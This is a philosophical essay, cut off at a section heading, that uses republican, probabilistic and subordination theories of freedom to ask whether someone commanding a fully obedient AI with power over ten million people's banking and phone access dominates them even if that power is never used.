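# Does controlling an obedient AI dominate others even if its power is never used?

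## What domination means and what an obedient AI is

In republican political philosophy, domination means being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, even if the agent never uses it. "Republican" here refers to the Roman republic, not the American party. Roman writers contrasted the free person, the *liber*, with the slave, the *servus*, who lived at the will of a master, the *dominus*. In the 1980s and 1990s the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed that contrast into a modern theory of liberty, in which a free person is someone who has no master.

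Isaiah Berlin described an older rival to this theory in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". On this "negative" idea of freedom, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* calls this probably the dominant conception of liberty today, at least among English-speaking philosophers. Republican freedom is also negative in a broad sense, because it doesn't require people to achieve self-mastery or live well. But it requires that nobody have the power to interfere with them, even if nobody uses that power.

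A standard example shows how freedom as non-interference differs from freedom as non-domination. A master has the power to whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he is good-natured and lets them do as they please. Under freedom as non-interference, the slaves have some freedom, while under freedom as non-domination they are unfree because everything they do depends on his permission.

### Interference, power and control

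Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts four ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Replacement usually means attaching a penalty. If an employee would lose her job for criticising the government, her original option of criticising it has been replaced by a worse one. Misrepresentation includes manipulation as well as lies. Offering a reward that someone can turn down is not interference, because it leaves the original option in place and adds another (Pettit 2024, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*), but an offer they cannot refuse is interference, even if they welcome it.

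Not everyone accepts this list. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that only removing an option takes away freedom, and Philippe Van Parijs holds that an agent can interfere without knowing it. Republicans require interference to be intentional because they object to being subject to other people's wills. They would count closing every bank in a city as interference if a person did it, but not if a storm did.

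Domination is then a matter of who has the power to do such things. The best-known definition comes from Pettit's work of 1997, which Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, takes as her starting point. Put in terms of a man and a woman, he dominates her to the extent that

1. he has a capacity to interfere with her,
2. he can use it on an arbitrary basis, and
3. it bears on particular choices that are open to her.

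The capacity must be "more or less ready to be exercised", in Pettit's words. A villain who left his gun at home might come to dominate the people he meets in the park, but he does not dominate them yet. The third clause limits domination to particular choices, so an employer may dominate a worker in what she says about politics but not in whom she marries. The phrase "to the extent that" makes domination a matter of degree, which depends on whether the power rests on a lucky opportunity or a lasting advantage, how heavy a penalty its holder can threaten, and how many obstacles the holder faces.

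The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble, because it sounds like a complaint about how someone behaves. Pettit separates an arbitrary *power of interference*, meaning an unchecked one, from a power of *arbitrary interference*, which suggests bad or capricious use. A landlord who can evict any tenant at will has arbitrary power even if he only ever evicts those who wreck their flats, because only his own judgment limits what he does. If a judge rules on a whim and a higher court overturns her ruling, she has used her power badly, but that power was checked.

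Power can be discretionary without being arbitrary. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, wide discretion. Republican theorists do not think this makes citizens less free, as long as the bank must pursue publicly understood goals by permitted means and answer for how it does so. The definition also deliberately leaves out injustice. If only unjust power could be arbitrary, we would have to settle what justice requires before we could say whether anyone was free, and the theory of freedom would become a general theory of the human good. Calling a power dominating therefore doesn't imply that its holder has done anything wrong.

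Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" for clarity, without changing his view. According to Simpson (2017) in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) holds that a person is free in a choice to the extent that no one else has a power of interfering in it that she does not control. She controls the power if the other person can use it only on terms that she imposes. In Pettit's example, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. When she begs for a bottle that evening and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions. If he kept the key back to spite her, or even out of concern for her health, he would be acting on his own will and would dominate her.

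*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. "Nobody" covers individuals and suitably organised groups, such as companies and states.

"Control" has two senses in this literature. In the short formula, control is what an outside check does to the powerful party. Elsewhere, Pettit uses the word for what the powerful party does to everyone else. He distinguishes active control, where someone hinders a choice or would do so if the chooser picked the wrong option, from standby control, where someone holds back but could step in if they wanted to. To illustrate standby control, he takes Berlin's comparison of a free choice to a set of open doors and adds a doorkeeper, who can shut any of them at his own discretion but today is letting people through. An *uncontrolled*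 power, then, is one that lets its holder control others while no one effectively controls the holder.

Republicans disagree about who must check the powerful. Some say it must be the affected person herself, directly or indirectly. Others also accept checks by people who make common cause with her, or by laws that everyone knows and that reliably bind the powerful. They broadly agree on how strong the check must be. It must protect her even if what she wants changes and, above all, even if what the powerful party wants changes, so the powerful party's goodwill is not enough.

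### Basic liberties, private power and the state

Other people can spoil countless small choices, and a theory that objected to every such power would be implausible. Republicans therefore concentrate on the basic liberties, the choices that a society protects equally for everyone. Pettit requires that everyone be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, which rules out a liberty to take whatever one likes. They must also keep their appeal when many people exercise them together, which rules out a liberty to address a meeting whenever one wishes, since nobody enjoys speaking while everyone else is speaking. The freedoms of speech, religion, association and movement meet both conditions, as do the freedoms to own and trade property and to change jobs. Someone who has adequate security in these choices, equal to everyone else's, is a free person, even if richer neighbours can do more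 with the same liberties.

Pettit's rough measure of adequate security is the "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of their power to interfere. Passing the test does not require complete protection, which no law could provide.

The list of basic liberties changes with culture and technology. Pettit's examples for present-day societies include managing one's affairs, communicating with others, obtaining material resources and entering contracts. He does not mention bank accounts or telephones, but in a country where wages, rent and medical appointments all pass through a few electronic systems, a person shut out of those systems can do very little on Pettit's list.

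Roman usage also has names for two sources of domination. *Dominium* is domination by private parties, such as a husband over a wife under the old marriage laws, or a boss over workers he can fire at will. *Imperium* is domination by the state. The state protects people from dominium by enforcing laws against those who would interfere with them, but this gives the state itself a large power to interfere. Pettit argues that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it, through elections, courts and, as a last resort, their readiness to resist. Simpson argues that this fails, because a people strong enough to restrain its government is also strong enough to crush any one of its members.

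### The obedient AI and the director

The *principal* of an AI system is the person or organisation whose commands it carries out. An *obedient AI* here means a system that carries out every command from its principal that it can. It has no scruples or interests that could lead it to refuse, and no rule from its maker that overrides the principal's commands. An obedient AI can be weak, or capable enough to run a country's payment networks.

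Full obedience is an assumption of the question. Present systems refuse some requests because their developers trained them to, and they sometimes do things that nobody told them to do. The assumption is useful because it leaves only the principal's will to consider. Most neo-republicans hold that only agents can dominate, meaning beings or organised groups that act intentionally on beliefs and desires, and it is hard to determine whether an AI system is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses warehouse and delivery workers whose supervisor is an algorithm that assigns their work, cuts their paid hours and can even dismiss them, all by standards that it generates itself. The workers typically cannot contest the result, and it is debatable who, if anyone, dominates them. Full obedience mostly removes this difficulty, because what the system would do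 to a person depends on what its principal tells it to do.

Suppose the director of a private firm alone commands an obedient AI. With one instruction, the director could have it cut any of ten million residents off from their bank, phone and records, and no law, board or colleague could stop this. The director has never given that instruction and has no plans to. The residents' daily lives are the same as before.

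On the definitions above, the director seems to dominate others even if the power is never used. Cutting someone off would remove options. Restoring the service on condition that she stopped criticising the firm would replace an option with a worse one, and letting her know that this might happen would be a threat. The capacity is ready for use, nothing outside the director controls it, and the choices at stake are close to the centre of any modern list of basic liberties. Because the director is a private person, this would be dominium, though on a scale more familiar from states. If a head of government controlled the same system, it would be imperium. On the view of freedom as non-interference, however, nobody has lost any freedom, because nobody has interfered with anyone.

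To get from these quick answers to a considered one, we need to answer four questions. Does a power that its holder never uses take away anyone's freedom, or does it only create a risk that somebody will lose some? If it does take away freedom, does the director dominate all ten million residents at once, despite never having heard of most of them, or only some smaller number? What changes if a court, a regulator or the residents themselves can block the instruction? And if the head of a rival firm commands an equally capable system, does each limit the other's power, or do both now dominate the residents?

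## Why a power that is never used can still dominate

Republicans defend the claim that unused power takes away freedom mainly with the example of the kindly master and his slave. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, collects the passages of Pettit's 1997 book that rely on it, including some in which the slave gets his way by being cunning or fawning. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

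1. A kindly master never interferes with his slave's choices.
2. The slave is unfree all the same.
3. So something other than interference makes him unfree.
4. What remains between the two men is the master's uncontrolled power to interfere.
5. So an uncontrolled power to interfere makes a person unfree even if its holder never uses it.

Hardly anyone disputes that a kind master's slave is unfree, and a theory of freedom that called him free would get an easy case wrong. But some critics doubt that any master, however kind, could leave a slave entirely alone. Others say the relationship involves more than the power itself, such as some likelihood that the master will use it, or a difference in rank.

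Republicans also have two reasons for blaming the power itself that don't rely on the example of slavery. One is that people under such a power make their choices only by permission. Pettit imagines an employer who can fire staff for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. A worker can then speak her mind only if she wants to and her employer is willing to let her. If she were free in the matter, wanting to would be enough. Even if the employer is very tolerant and wishes the law didn't give him this power, she still depends on his goodwill lasting.

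The other reason is that an unused power makes it sensible to flatter whoever holds it, and republicans argue that flattery cannot make people free. They draw on Berlin's objection to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a hindrance takes away my freedom only if it stops me from doing what I want to do. As Pettit retells the objection, Hobbes's view absurdly implies that a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison life. A locked door must therefore count as a hindrance even for someone with no wish to go through it. Similarly, if freedom were just non-interference, a slave could free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone. Republicans find this equally absurd, because the master can still interfere whenever he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination reports a similar point by the feminist philosopher Victoria Costa. If domination required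 actual or attempted interference, women who escape interference by seduction, ingratiation or avoidance would not count as dominated.

### Whether only the likelihood of interference matters

Defenders of freedom as non-interference have a good answer to much of this. They can agree that unused power reduces freedom and attribute the reduction to the chance that somebody will use it.

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson define freedom as the absence of *probable* external impediments to action. In their example, the owners of a house would like to paint it white, but a city ordinance forbids white houses. The ordinance affects their freedom long before a constable comes to arrest them, so actual interference can't be the only kind that counts. Goodin and Jackson don't count every conceivable interference either, because then nobody would be free to do anything.

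Carter and Kramer reach a similar position. They say that people who live under a dominating power are less free because they are in fact more likely to suffer interference than people who don't. Shnayderman (2012), in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, explains that the correct probability of interference at a given moment determines how free a person is at that moment, whether or not anyone goes on to interfere. So even on this account, the fact that the director has never given the instruction doesn't make the residents fully free. On the measure described in *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination*, we are unfree in proportion to the likelihood that interference will materialise. The chance of a violent attack in a country under the rule of law is so low that we should ignore it. As a rough formula, if someone would stop me with probability *p* were I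 to take an option, I am free to take it to degree 1 − *p*.

The words "were I to take it" let Carter and Kramer deal with the flattering slave. Suppose his master punishes him one time in a hundred while he flatters and nine times in ten when he is insolent. Carter and Kramer look at what would happen if he stopped flattering. He can speak his mind and escape punishment only one time in ten, so he is very unfree, and flattery has not freed him. If only actual interference counted, he would be 99% free. The argument from ingratiation therefore defeats the theory that only actual interference counts, but not Carter and Kramer's.

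The two sides disagree about a master who would leave even an insolent slave alone. Here *p* is close to zero for everything the slave might do, so Carter and Kramer accept that this master hardly reduces the slave's freedom. They think slavery very reliably brings unfreedom because of how masters behave, and democracy very reliably brings freedom because of how governments behave. On their view, if a dictator were reliably gentler than an elected government, his subjects would be freer. Pettit thinks a slave is unfree simply by being a slave, however masters usually behave.

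Probability theorists also have their own examples. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower a whole community but has no wish to, and who withdraws to a nearby hill. Marilyn Friedman points to persuasive people who could talk the gullible out of their savings but never do. If these people dominate their neighbours, domination is so common that it's hard to see why anyone should object to it. Friedman concludes that only actual or attempted interference dominates. Ian Shapiro's example is a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but, as everyone knows, only beats up black children. He has the same power over all of them, but it seems strange to say that he dominates the white children as much as the black children.

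A republican can reply to Shapiro that the black children suffer both domination and assault (or the constant prospect of it), and that a theory of domination needn't cover every evil in the playground. This reply works as long as republicans don't claim that domination is the only political evil. The giant is a harder case. Republicans say that he does dominate the community, since he could come down from the hill whenever he chose, but this may not persuade people who don't already share their view.

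### Kolodny's objection and his alternative

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, accepts that the master-slave relation is objectionable even when the master is kind, but he thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he calls them "possibilists" because they object to another person merely on the ground that he could treat them badly. According to Kolodny, this complaint amounts to saying that the person treats them badly in some imaginary world.

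Kolodny himself holds that each of us has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit calls this ideal non-subordination. A person can rank below another by being under the other's power, by having less power over third parties, or by receiving less regard for no good reason. Such differences are objectionable only when they are "untempered". A flight attendant's power over a passenger is tempered because it covers only a few things and ends when the passenger leaves the plane. Kolodny's paradigm cases of untempered hierarchy are bondage and caste, where nothing limits the superior's standing and there is no way out.

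On this account, power over someone becomes subordination only if it shows up in how the parties actually live with each other. Pettit sets out three ways this can happen. The stronger party may exercise the power. He may endorse it, for instance by welcoming it, accepting gifts meant to placate him, or wanting others to think more highly of him because of it. Or the weaker party may submit, by feeling anxious about how he might use the power or grateful that he hasn't. If none of these holds, there is a difference in strength but no subordination. Hence, as Icardi (2025) points out in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Kolodny holds that the gentle giant on his hill subordinates nobody, while republicans generally agree that he dominates the community.

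In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny describes domination as an "unstable amalgam" of two separate worries, one about insulation from invasion, meaning protection against what others might do to our bodies and property, and the other about hierarchy. He thinks that once the two are separated, each theorist has to choose between them. Icardi had suggested a middle way through Gädeke's version of republicanism, in which a power dominates only if it rests on a lasting social asymmetry and not on a lucky encounter. Kolodny replies that this version doesn't avoid the choice, because it is already a theory of social hierarchy that still uses the word "domination".

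### What Pettit says in reply

Pettit's main answer in 2026 is to distinguish what is possible *for* an agent from the mere possibility *that* some agent should arise. If the director can cut a resident off by giving an instruction, then interfering with her is possible for the director now, just as a parked car can do 100 miles an hour. If nobody has such a system but somebody might build one, then she might one day be under such a power, but she isn't yet.

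Suppose the firm's engineers switch the system on. The residents previously faced the possibility that someone would come to dominate them, and now the director does, even if the chance that anyone will cut them off has barely changed. In making his charge of possibilism, Kolodny fails to distinguish these two situations. Pettit adds that Kolodny admits elsewhere in his book that my power over you depends on what I *can* do to you as well as what I do.

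According to Pettit, the distinction gives people two separate reasons for concern. A probability-based concern is about how likely someone is to interfere with them, and it arises in both kinds of case. A power-based concern is about being in somebody's power. It arises only when interference is possible for an actual agent, and it stays the same however small the probability gets. Pettit has argued with probability theorists since at least *Freedom and probability* (2008), his comment on Goodin and Jackson. Here he concedes that probability matters and that people will reasonably worry more as it rises, without giving up his main point.

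This answers Kolodny's charge, since a power is an actual feature of the person who has it. I don't think it answers Carter and Kramer. They never denied that the master really has the power. They say that the power matters only because of what it makes likely, and calling the rest a "power-based concern" only names what is in dispute. The older argument about permission does support the power-based concern. If a choice is mine only when I need nobody else's permission, then someone's power over it means it isn't mine, even if they will almost certainly never use that power. But the choice can still be mine if all that takes is being able to get what I choose very reliably.

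Pettit is less convincing when he attacks non-subordination itself. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where nineteenth-century law gives Torvald great power over his wife. Pettit argues that if subordination were the problem, it would be enough for Torvald to mean Nora well and perhaps regret his power, and the law would not need to change. He adds that Nora could also end her subordination herself by adopting an attitude of indifference or defiance. She would then have herself to blame if she failed, which is a harsh thing to say to the weaker party.

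Pettit's objection is too quick. On his own list, exercise, endorsement and submission are each enough for subordination. So Nora's defiance doesn't end her subordination while Torvald still enjoys being in charge, and his regret doesn't end it while she still feels anxious or grateful. Both of them would have to change. Kolodny can also ask for a better marriage law on other grounds, because he recognises a separate claim to insulation from invasion. But Pettit is still right that, on Kolodny's account, if both did change, they would have nothing left to complain of *as subordination*, even though Torvald could still control Nora's life tomorrow if he felt like it.

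### Two countries with the same risk

The theories are easier to compare with numbers. Take two countries of ten million people each.

In one country, the director commands the system, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the director will use it this year to cut off 10,000 people at random. In the other country, nobody has such a system, but there is a 1-in-100 chance that somebody will build or steal one this year, and a 1-in-10 chance that whoever gets it will use it before the year is out, also against 10,000 people at random. The chance that a system is used there this year is therefore also 1 in 1,000. In both countries, the expected number of victims is ten, each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them, and nothing the residents do changes these odds.

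Carter, Kramer, Goodin and Jackson would have to say that the people of the two countries are equally free, because they are equally likely to lose the same options for the same length of time. Since that chance is one in a million, a theorist who measures freedom by probability might well say that everyone in both countries is, for practical purposes, free.

A republican would say that the people in the director's country are unfree this year, including in the 999 cases out of 1,000 in which nothing happens. People in the country without a director are free today, even though they face a 1% chance that someone will come to dominate them before the year ends. A republican government should take that risk seriously.

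Kolodny's answer depends on what people think and feel, which the odds don't measure. If the residents of the director's country have never heard of the system, and the director takes no satisfaction in it, nobody is subordinated. If they know about it and it makes them anxious, they are subordinated to the director. People in the country without a director could be just as anxious about the same risk without being subordinated, because there is no superior for them to be anxious about. So if the residents know, Kolodny agrees with Pettit that something is wrong in the director's country that isn't wrong in the other, and that the odds don't explain it.

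Suppose the director were much more trustworthy, so that the chance of use in the director's country fell to one in a million per year while the other country's stayed at 1 in 1,000. Each resident of the director's country would then have a one-in-a-billion chance of being cut off, a thousand times lower than in the country without a director. Carter and Kramer should say that the director's people are now freer, but Pettit's concern would be unchanged because it is based on the director's power.

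I suspect that many people who sided with the republicans on the equal odds will hesitate over which of these countries they would rather live in, and Pettit's 2026 paper gives no rate at which to trade one concern against the other. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit gives non-interference a role in comparing regimes that do equally well or badly on republican grounds. If that were its *only* role, the country without a director would rank higher however dangerous it became, even if one resident in ten could expect to be cut off each year, which I find hard to believe. A republican can soften the result by counting the chance of future domination as well as present domination. A country that is very likely to fall under a worse power next year may then do worse than one under a mild power now. But this only helps when the danger comes from a new power that would last. It seems better to admit that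 being in someone's power and being cut off from your bank are separate bad things, and that a large enough difference in the second can outweigh the first.

The example also affects how a probability theorist should advise governments. If only the odds of interference count, replacing a checked but error-prone public agency with one very reliable person could make everybody freer. Carter and Kramer accept that this is possible in principle, but in practice they expect unchecked power to come with higher odds of interference, and there is plenty of historical evidence for that.

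### Whether slavery is a fair test

The republican argument relies on intuitions, and its strongest one, which comes from slavery, is open to doubt. The philosopher Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, remarks that lots of things are wrong with slavery and caste, and that "their wrongness is heavily overdetermined", meaning that it has several causes, each enough by itself. Masters beat slaves, take their work without pay and sell their children. The law gives slaves no standing, and free people look down on them. When we picture a kindly master, we are supposed to subtract the beatings and find that something is still wrong. But our sense of this may come from the other wrongs we forgot to subtract.

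Goldwater raises a version of this objection to the first step of the argument. He begins with a prisoner sitting quietly in his cell, whose walls interfere with him whether or not he pushes against them. Laws similarly make someone unfree to do an illegal thing before any policeman arrests her for it. A slave may want to get an education, denounce slavery in public, keep his children from being sold, or simply leave. Slave law commonly forbids all of these, and a master's private permission doesn't change the law, just as a Mafia don's permission doesn't make anyone free to commit murder. So the master interferes unless he really releases the slave, who is then no longer a slave.

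Goldwater thinks there can be no slave with whom nobody interferes. Pettit seems to have found one only because he implicitly imagines a slave who never wants anything the law or his master would refuse. This slave is like the contented prisoner, and republicans had already agreed with Berlin that contentment doesn't make anyone free.

I think Goldwater is right about legal slavery. The kindly master's slave is a bad test of whether power alone makes people unfree, because legal slavery always involves more than the master's power. Power alone may still be harmful, but we need cases that isolate it to find out.

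Pettit's employer is one example of a power that may dominate without being used. Imagine two firms in different countries, with the same pay, the same office hierarchy and equally tolerant bosses. Only one country forbids firing people for their political opinions. Neither boss has ever fired anyone for that, and no law in either country stops the workers from saying what they like. Still, the workers with legal protection seem better placed to speak their minds. Rank can't explain the difference, and neither can legal interference with the workers, since both firms are alike in these respects. The explanation might be that legal protection also lowers the odds of being fired. To rule that out, we would have to suppose that the odds are the same in both firms, and people's intuitions then become less certain.

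The director's case separates power from the other wrongs of slavery more cleanly than the kindly master's does. Nobody owns the residents, no law bars them from anything, and nobody need look down on them. If the director's power makes them unfree, it does so without those other wrongs. People who feel sure that the kindly master dominates but unsure about the director are probably reacting in part to the rest of slavery. The argument from permission doesn't depend on the rest of slavery, so it applies to the director as much as to the master.

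### What each theory implies about the director

Friedman counts only actual or attempted interference as domination, so on that view the director dominates nobody. Thomas Wartenberg's work suggests an intermediate position: someone's unused power over me can dominate me if they have used it before on me or on someone like me. For example, a boss who fires my colleagues at will doesn't need to threaten me. The director has never used the system on anyone, so this position gives the same result as Friedman's. But if the director used it to take away one resident's bank account, the other residents would have reason to be careful, and the director could then dominate them without using it again.

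Goldwater's account could support either answer. He compares a prison wall to a ring of guards, who confine a prisoner just as well. If the guards choose to let the prisoner leave, though, he is as free as if the wall had a hole in it. A director who lets everyone do as they please is like these guards, so the residents would be free. But Goldwater also suggests that being subject to another person's will is itself a lasting state of interference. If so, the director is already interfering with the residents, and Goldwater's disagreement with republicans is mostly about terminology.

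Carter, Kramer, Goodin and Jackson need to estimate how likely the director is to use the system, and how that would change if residents did things the director disliked. The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. A director with a 5% chance of using the system each year would still have more than a one-in-three chance of not using it in twenty years. To be 95% sure from the record alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000, the residents would need about 3,000 years without use. Anyone who claims that the residents are as good as free needs other evidence, about the director's character or about what would happen to a director who gave the order. If that evidence is good enough, the residents are as good as free, and there is no further complaint about the power.

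For Kolodny, whether the director subordinates anyone would depend on people's attitudes. A director who keeps the system secret and takes no pleasure in it subordinates nobody, however dangerous the system is, though the residents may still have a claim to better protection against it. Once the system becomes public, it's hard to believe that none of the ten million residents will feel anxious or grateful, and those who do will be subordinate to the director. Nothing tempers their subordination, because the power is lasting, reaches into most of life, and is hard to escape. If the director accepts favours from people who hope to stay connected, or likes the deference, that counts as endorsement, and even the residents who refuse to be impressed are subordinate once they notice it.

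For Pettit and Lovett, the director dominates others whether or not anyone is anxious and however small the odds that the power will be used. It is a further question whether this holds for every resident, or for a director who doesn't realise what the system can do, and there is also the objection that groups of ordinary people would then dominate everyone too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that only outside checks can reduce domination, unless something inside the powerful person, such as a deep-seated neurosis, disables them. A director who physically couldn't bring themselves to give the order would therefore lack the power, but one who has sworn never to give it still has it, and could end the domination only by giving up the system or accepting a check that someone else can enforce.

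## How obedience gives one person a power that once needed many

A ruler who wants to cut a critic off from her bank, phone and records normally needs a bank manager to freeze the account, an engineer to disconnect the line and a clerk to lock the file. If they all refuse, she keeps access to all three. The director needs none of these people. To see how much this matters for domination, we need a way to tell who holds a power when using it takes more than one person.

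### The Can Do test

Kolodny suggested a test for this. He offers it on behalf of republicans without endorsing it. Simpson sets it out under the name "Can Do test". To find out whether one agent, B, has power over another, A, we

1. imagine that B decides to interfere with A,
2. keep everything else as it is, as far as possible, including what everybody else wants and intends, and
3. work out whether B succeeds.

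If B succeeds, B has the power. If B fails, B doesn't have it, however much B might like to.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Suppose a thug wants to beat up a shopkeeper in a town where the police would stop him. If we could also imagine the police changing their minds, every thug would have power over every shopkeeper, no matter how good the police were. So we have to assume the police would still stop him. The same rule applies to helpers. If a door takes two people to shut and one of them won't help, the other can't shut it at will. Anyone who wants to go through the door then depends on the person who is refusing.

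When we keep other people's wills fixed, B can still give orders, and we work out how the people around B would respond, given what they are like. Slavery depended on such responses. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, point out that a master's power rests on the foreman who carries out his instructions, and on the courts and officers who enforce property in human beings. In their example, the master only has to get out of his chair, cross the lawn in the heat and speak to the foreman. The master's decision is enough, even though he never touches the slave, because the foreman will do as he says.

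### Three masters and one slave

Simpson thinks the Can Do test overlooks some domination. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two could together.

Suppose one master wants to attack and is looking for a partner, while the other two are kind and turn him down. If either kind master changed her mind, the slave would be attacked at once. So each kind master passes the Can Do test, and the slave depends on the goodwill of both. Oddly, the aggressive master fails the test, because he can't do anything to the slave while the others refuse.

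Suppose all three masters are kind. No single master could harm the slave just by changing his mind, so nobody passes the test, and the slave seems to be free. Simpson finds this hard to accept. The slave would still be wise to flatter his masters, since two of them might turn against him, and republicans usually treat the need to flatter as a sign of unfreedom.

He makes the same point with a more realistic case. A Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", draws water from a village well that upper-caste people also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any single attacker. If an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack, the Dalit plainly depends on the other villagers' refusal. If every villager sincerely came to reject caste, he could draw his water without worrying about an attack. But only the villagers' beliefs would have changed,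 and republicans say that a powerful person's good convictions don't make anyone free.

Simpson therefore adds a "Can Do Together" test. We imagine that every member of a group wants to act together to interfere with someone, while everyone outside the group stays as they are. The group passes if it would succeed. The three kind masters pass, and so do the customers in almost any café and most small groups of neighbours. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest person can kill the strongest by "confederacy with others". Kings and generals are vulnerable to such groups too, and so are people who live among saints, since only conscience holds the saints back. If such groups dominate, everyone who lives in a society is unfree, and republican freedom is impossible.

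Simpson has a good answer to the obvious objection that a group can't have a power before it forms. Suppose three officials have to turn their keys at the same instant to launch a nuclear missile. None can launch it alone or wait to see what the others do, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody has the power to launch it. Or suppose some bathers could form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer. When one of them shouts "Can we save him?", the right answer is yes, although they haven't formed the chain yet.

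Republicans also need loose groups to have powers of this kind, because they rely on the people's readiness to resist the government, and no citizen can resist it alone. So if loose groups have no such powers, nobody controls the state and it dominates everyone. But if they do, our neighbours dominate us.

### When a group can do something

Lovett and Pettit reply that some loose groups have powers and others don't. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living near her route could attack her successfully, but one attacker alone would fail, because she could run away and report him. Take two of these neighbours at random and suppose that each of them actually wants to attack her with a partner. According to Lovett and Pettit, even this isn't enough to give them the power to do it. They also need to

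- know that they both want to attack her, know that the other knows, and so on, and
- have an obvious plan in common, such as a time and place to meet.

Random neighbours don't meet these conditions, and trying to meet them is risky, because a man who goes door to door asking for help to mug a jogger is likely to be shunned or arrested. Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets the conditions a *capable* team, which could act as soon as its members wanted to. Other groups that might combine are only *potential* teams, and these don't dominate anyone.

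Ingham and Lovett reach a similar conclusion with game theory. On their account, a group has the ability to stop someone from doing something if its members would succeed by acting together, and if they would act together if each wanted it enough. Simpson's test covers only the first condition, because he asks us to imagine them acting together.

The members of a group can all want something enough to make acting together worthwhile and still not act. Suppose two neighbours would each gain 5 from keeping a third off the street, but it takes both of them to do it, and each loses 1 by taking part. If both take part, each comes out 4 ahead. If only one does, he loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. So each should take part if he expects the other to, and stay at home if he doesn't. If each expects the other to stay at home, both stay at home, and raising the gain from 5 to 5,000 makes no difference,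 because one neighbour acting alone still achieves nothing. This can happen even if each knows how much the other wants to keep the third off the street. Real groups usually find it harder to act together, because their members are unsure what the others want and would rather let someone else take the risk.

This explains the village well better. The villagers' private opinions about caste matter less than what each villager expects the others to do. If they all reject caste and believe that the others do too, a villager who privately changes his mind will expect no support and do nothing, so the villagers as a group have no power over the Dalit. But if everyone knows that people in the area generally enforce caste rules together, a group of villagers can dominate him even if everyone at the well that day happens to reject caste.

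Pettit makes the same point with the example of a woman who walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate her if each of them knows the others would back him if he mocked her or told her to get out, even if they have arranged nothing in advance. In an ordinary café, a customer who shouted at her to leave would expect the others to stare at him, so she is not in anyone's power.

The reply works well for cafés and parks but less well for Simpson's three masters, who presumably know one another and could agree in one conversation. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear them. But they say that, unless the masters already meet the conditions, he has reason to fear only that they are likely to form a power over him, not a power they already have. This is a thin distinction to rest a slave's freedom on. A master who has to cross the lawn to speak to his foreman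 has power over the slave, while one who has to cross it to speak to another master may not. The difference must be that the foreman will certainly say yes. Simpson continued the argument in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019), but the difference between certain and uncertain helpers is what matters for the director's case.

### Ten officials and one system

Suppose that a ruler can cut a resident off only if ten officials each do their part. Whether he has power over her depends on what the officials would do if he gave the order. He passes the Can Do test, as the slave's master does, if all ten would carry it out, but he fails if even one would refuse and he couldn't get around that official. So human officials can make a ruler very powerful, but only if they are willing.

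With an obedient AI, this condition holds automatically. If the director decided to cut someone off, no other person would need to cooperate. Even if the system counts as having a will of its own, the will we hold fixed in the second step is a will to do what the director says, so the director's decision is enough.

If each of the ten officials has a 70% chance of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is about 3% (0.7^10). If the director gives the same instruction to an obedient system that can carry it out, the chance of compliance is 100%.

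The 3% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for real governments. It assumes that the ruler needs all ten officials. If any seven were enough, his chance would be about 65%. The figure also assumes that the officials don't influence one another, which is unrealistic because people who receive a shocking order look to see what their colleagues do. If the officials always all made the same choice, the chance would be 70%.

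The republican verdict depends on whether the ruler can interfere at will, not on any of these percentages. A person who doesn't know the officials might say there is a 3% chance that all ten would comply, but their characters may already settle what they would do. One of them might refuse such an order whatever the consequences for her, in which case the ruler has no power to cut anyone off. Or all ten might obey without hesitation, in which case he has as much power as the director. So the 3% is the chance that the ruler dominates the residents, not the degree to which he does. If the officials haven't made up their minds, he can gamble on their support, but he can't interfere at will.

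The percentages also leave out how likely each of them is to give the order. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-100 chance that the ruler orders his officials to cut a certain resident off, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the director tells the system to do it. Her yearly risk is then about 1 in 3,500 under the ruler and 1 in 10,000 under the director. So the person who needs no helpers can be the smaller threat, but Pettit's concern about power would still apply to the director.

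Republicans do have a difficulty here, because human compliance comes in degrees and the Can Do test gives a yes or a no. Pettit's definition covers a power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will". If each official would comply with probability 0.999, the ruler would get his way 99% of the time, and it would be silly to say he lacks the power. At 0.95 each, he would get his way about 60% of the time, and it isn't clear what to say. Republicans haven't named a level of reliability at which a ruler's influence over his staff becomes a power over everyone else. They don't need one for the director, since full obedience would meet any level they could reasonably choose.

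### What happens when the collaborators go

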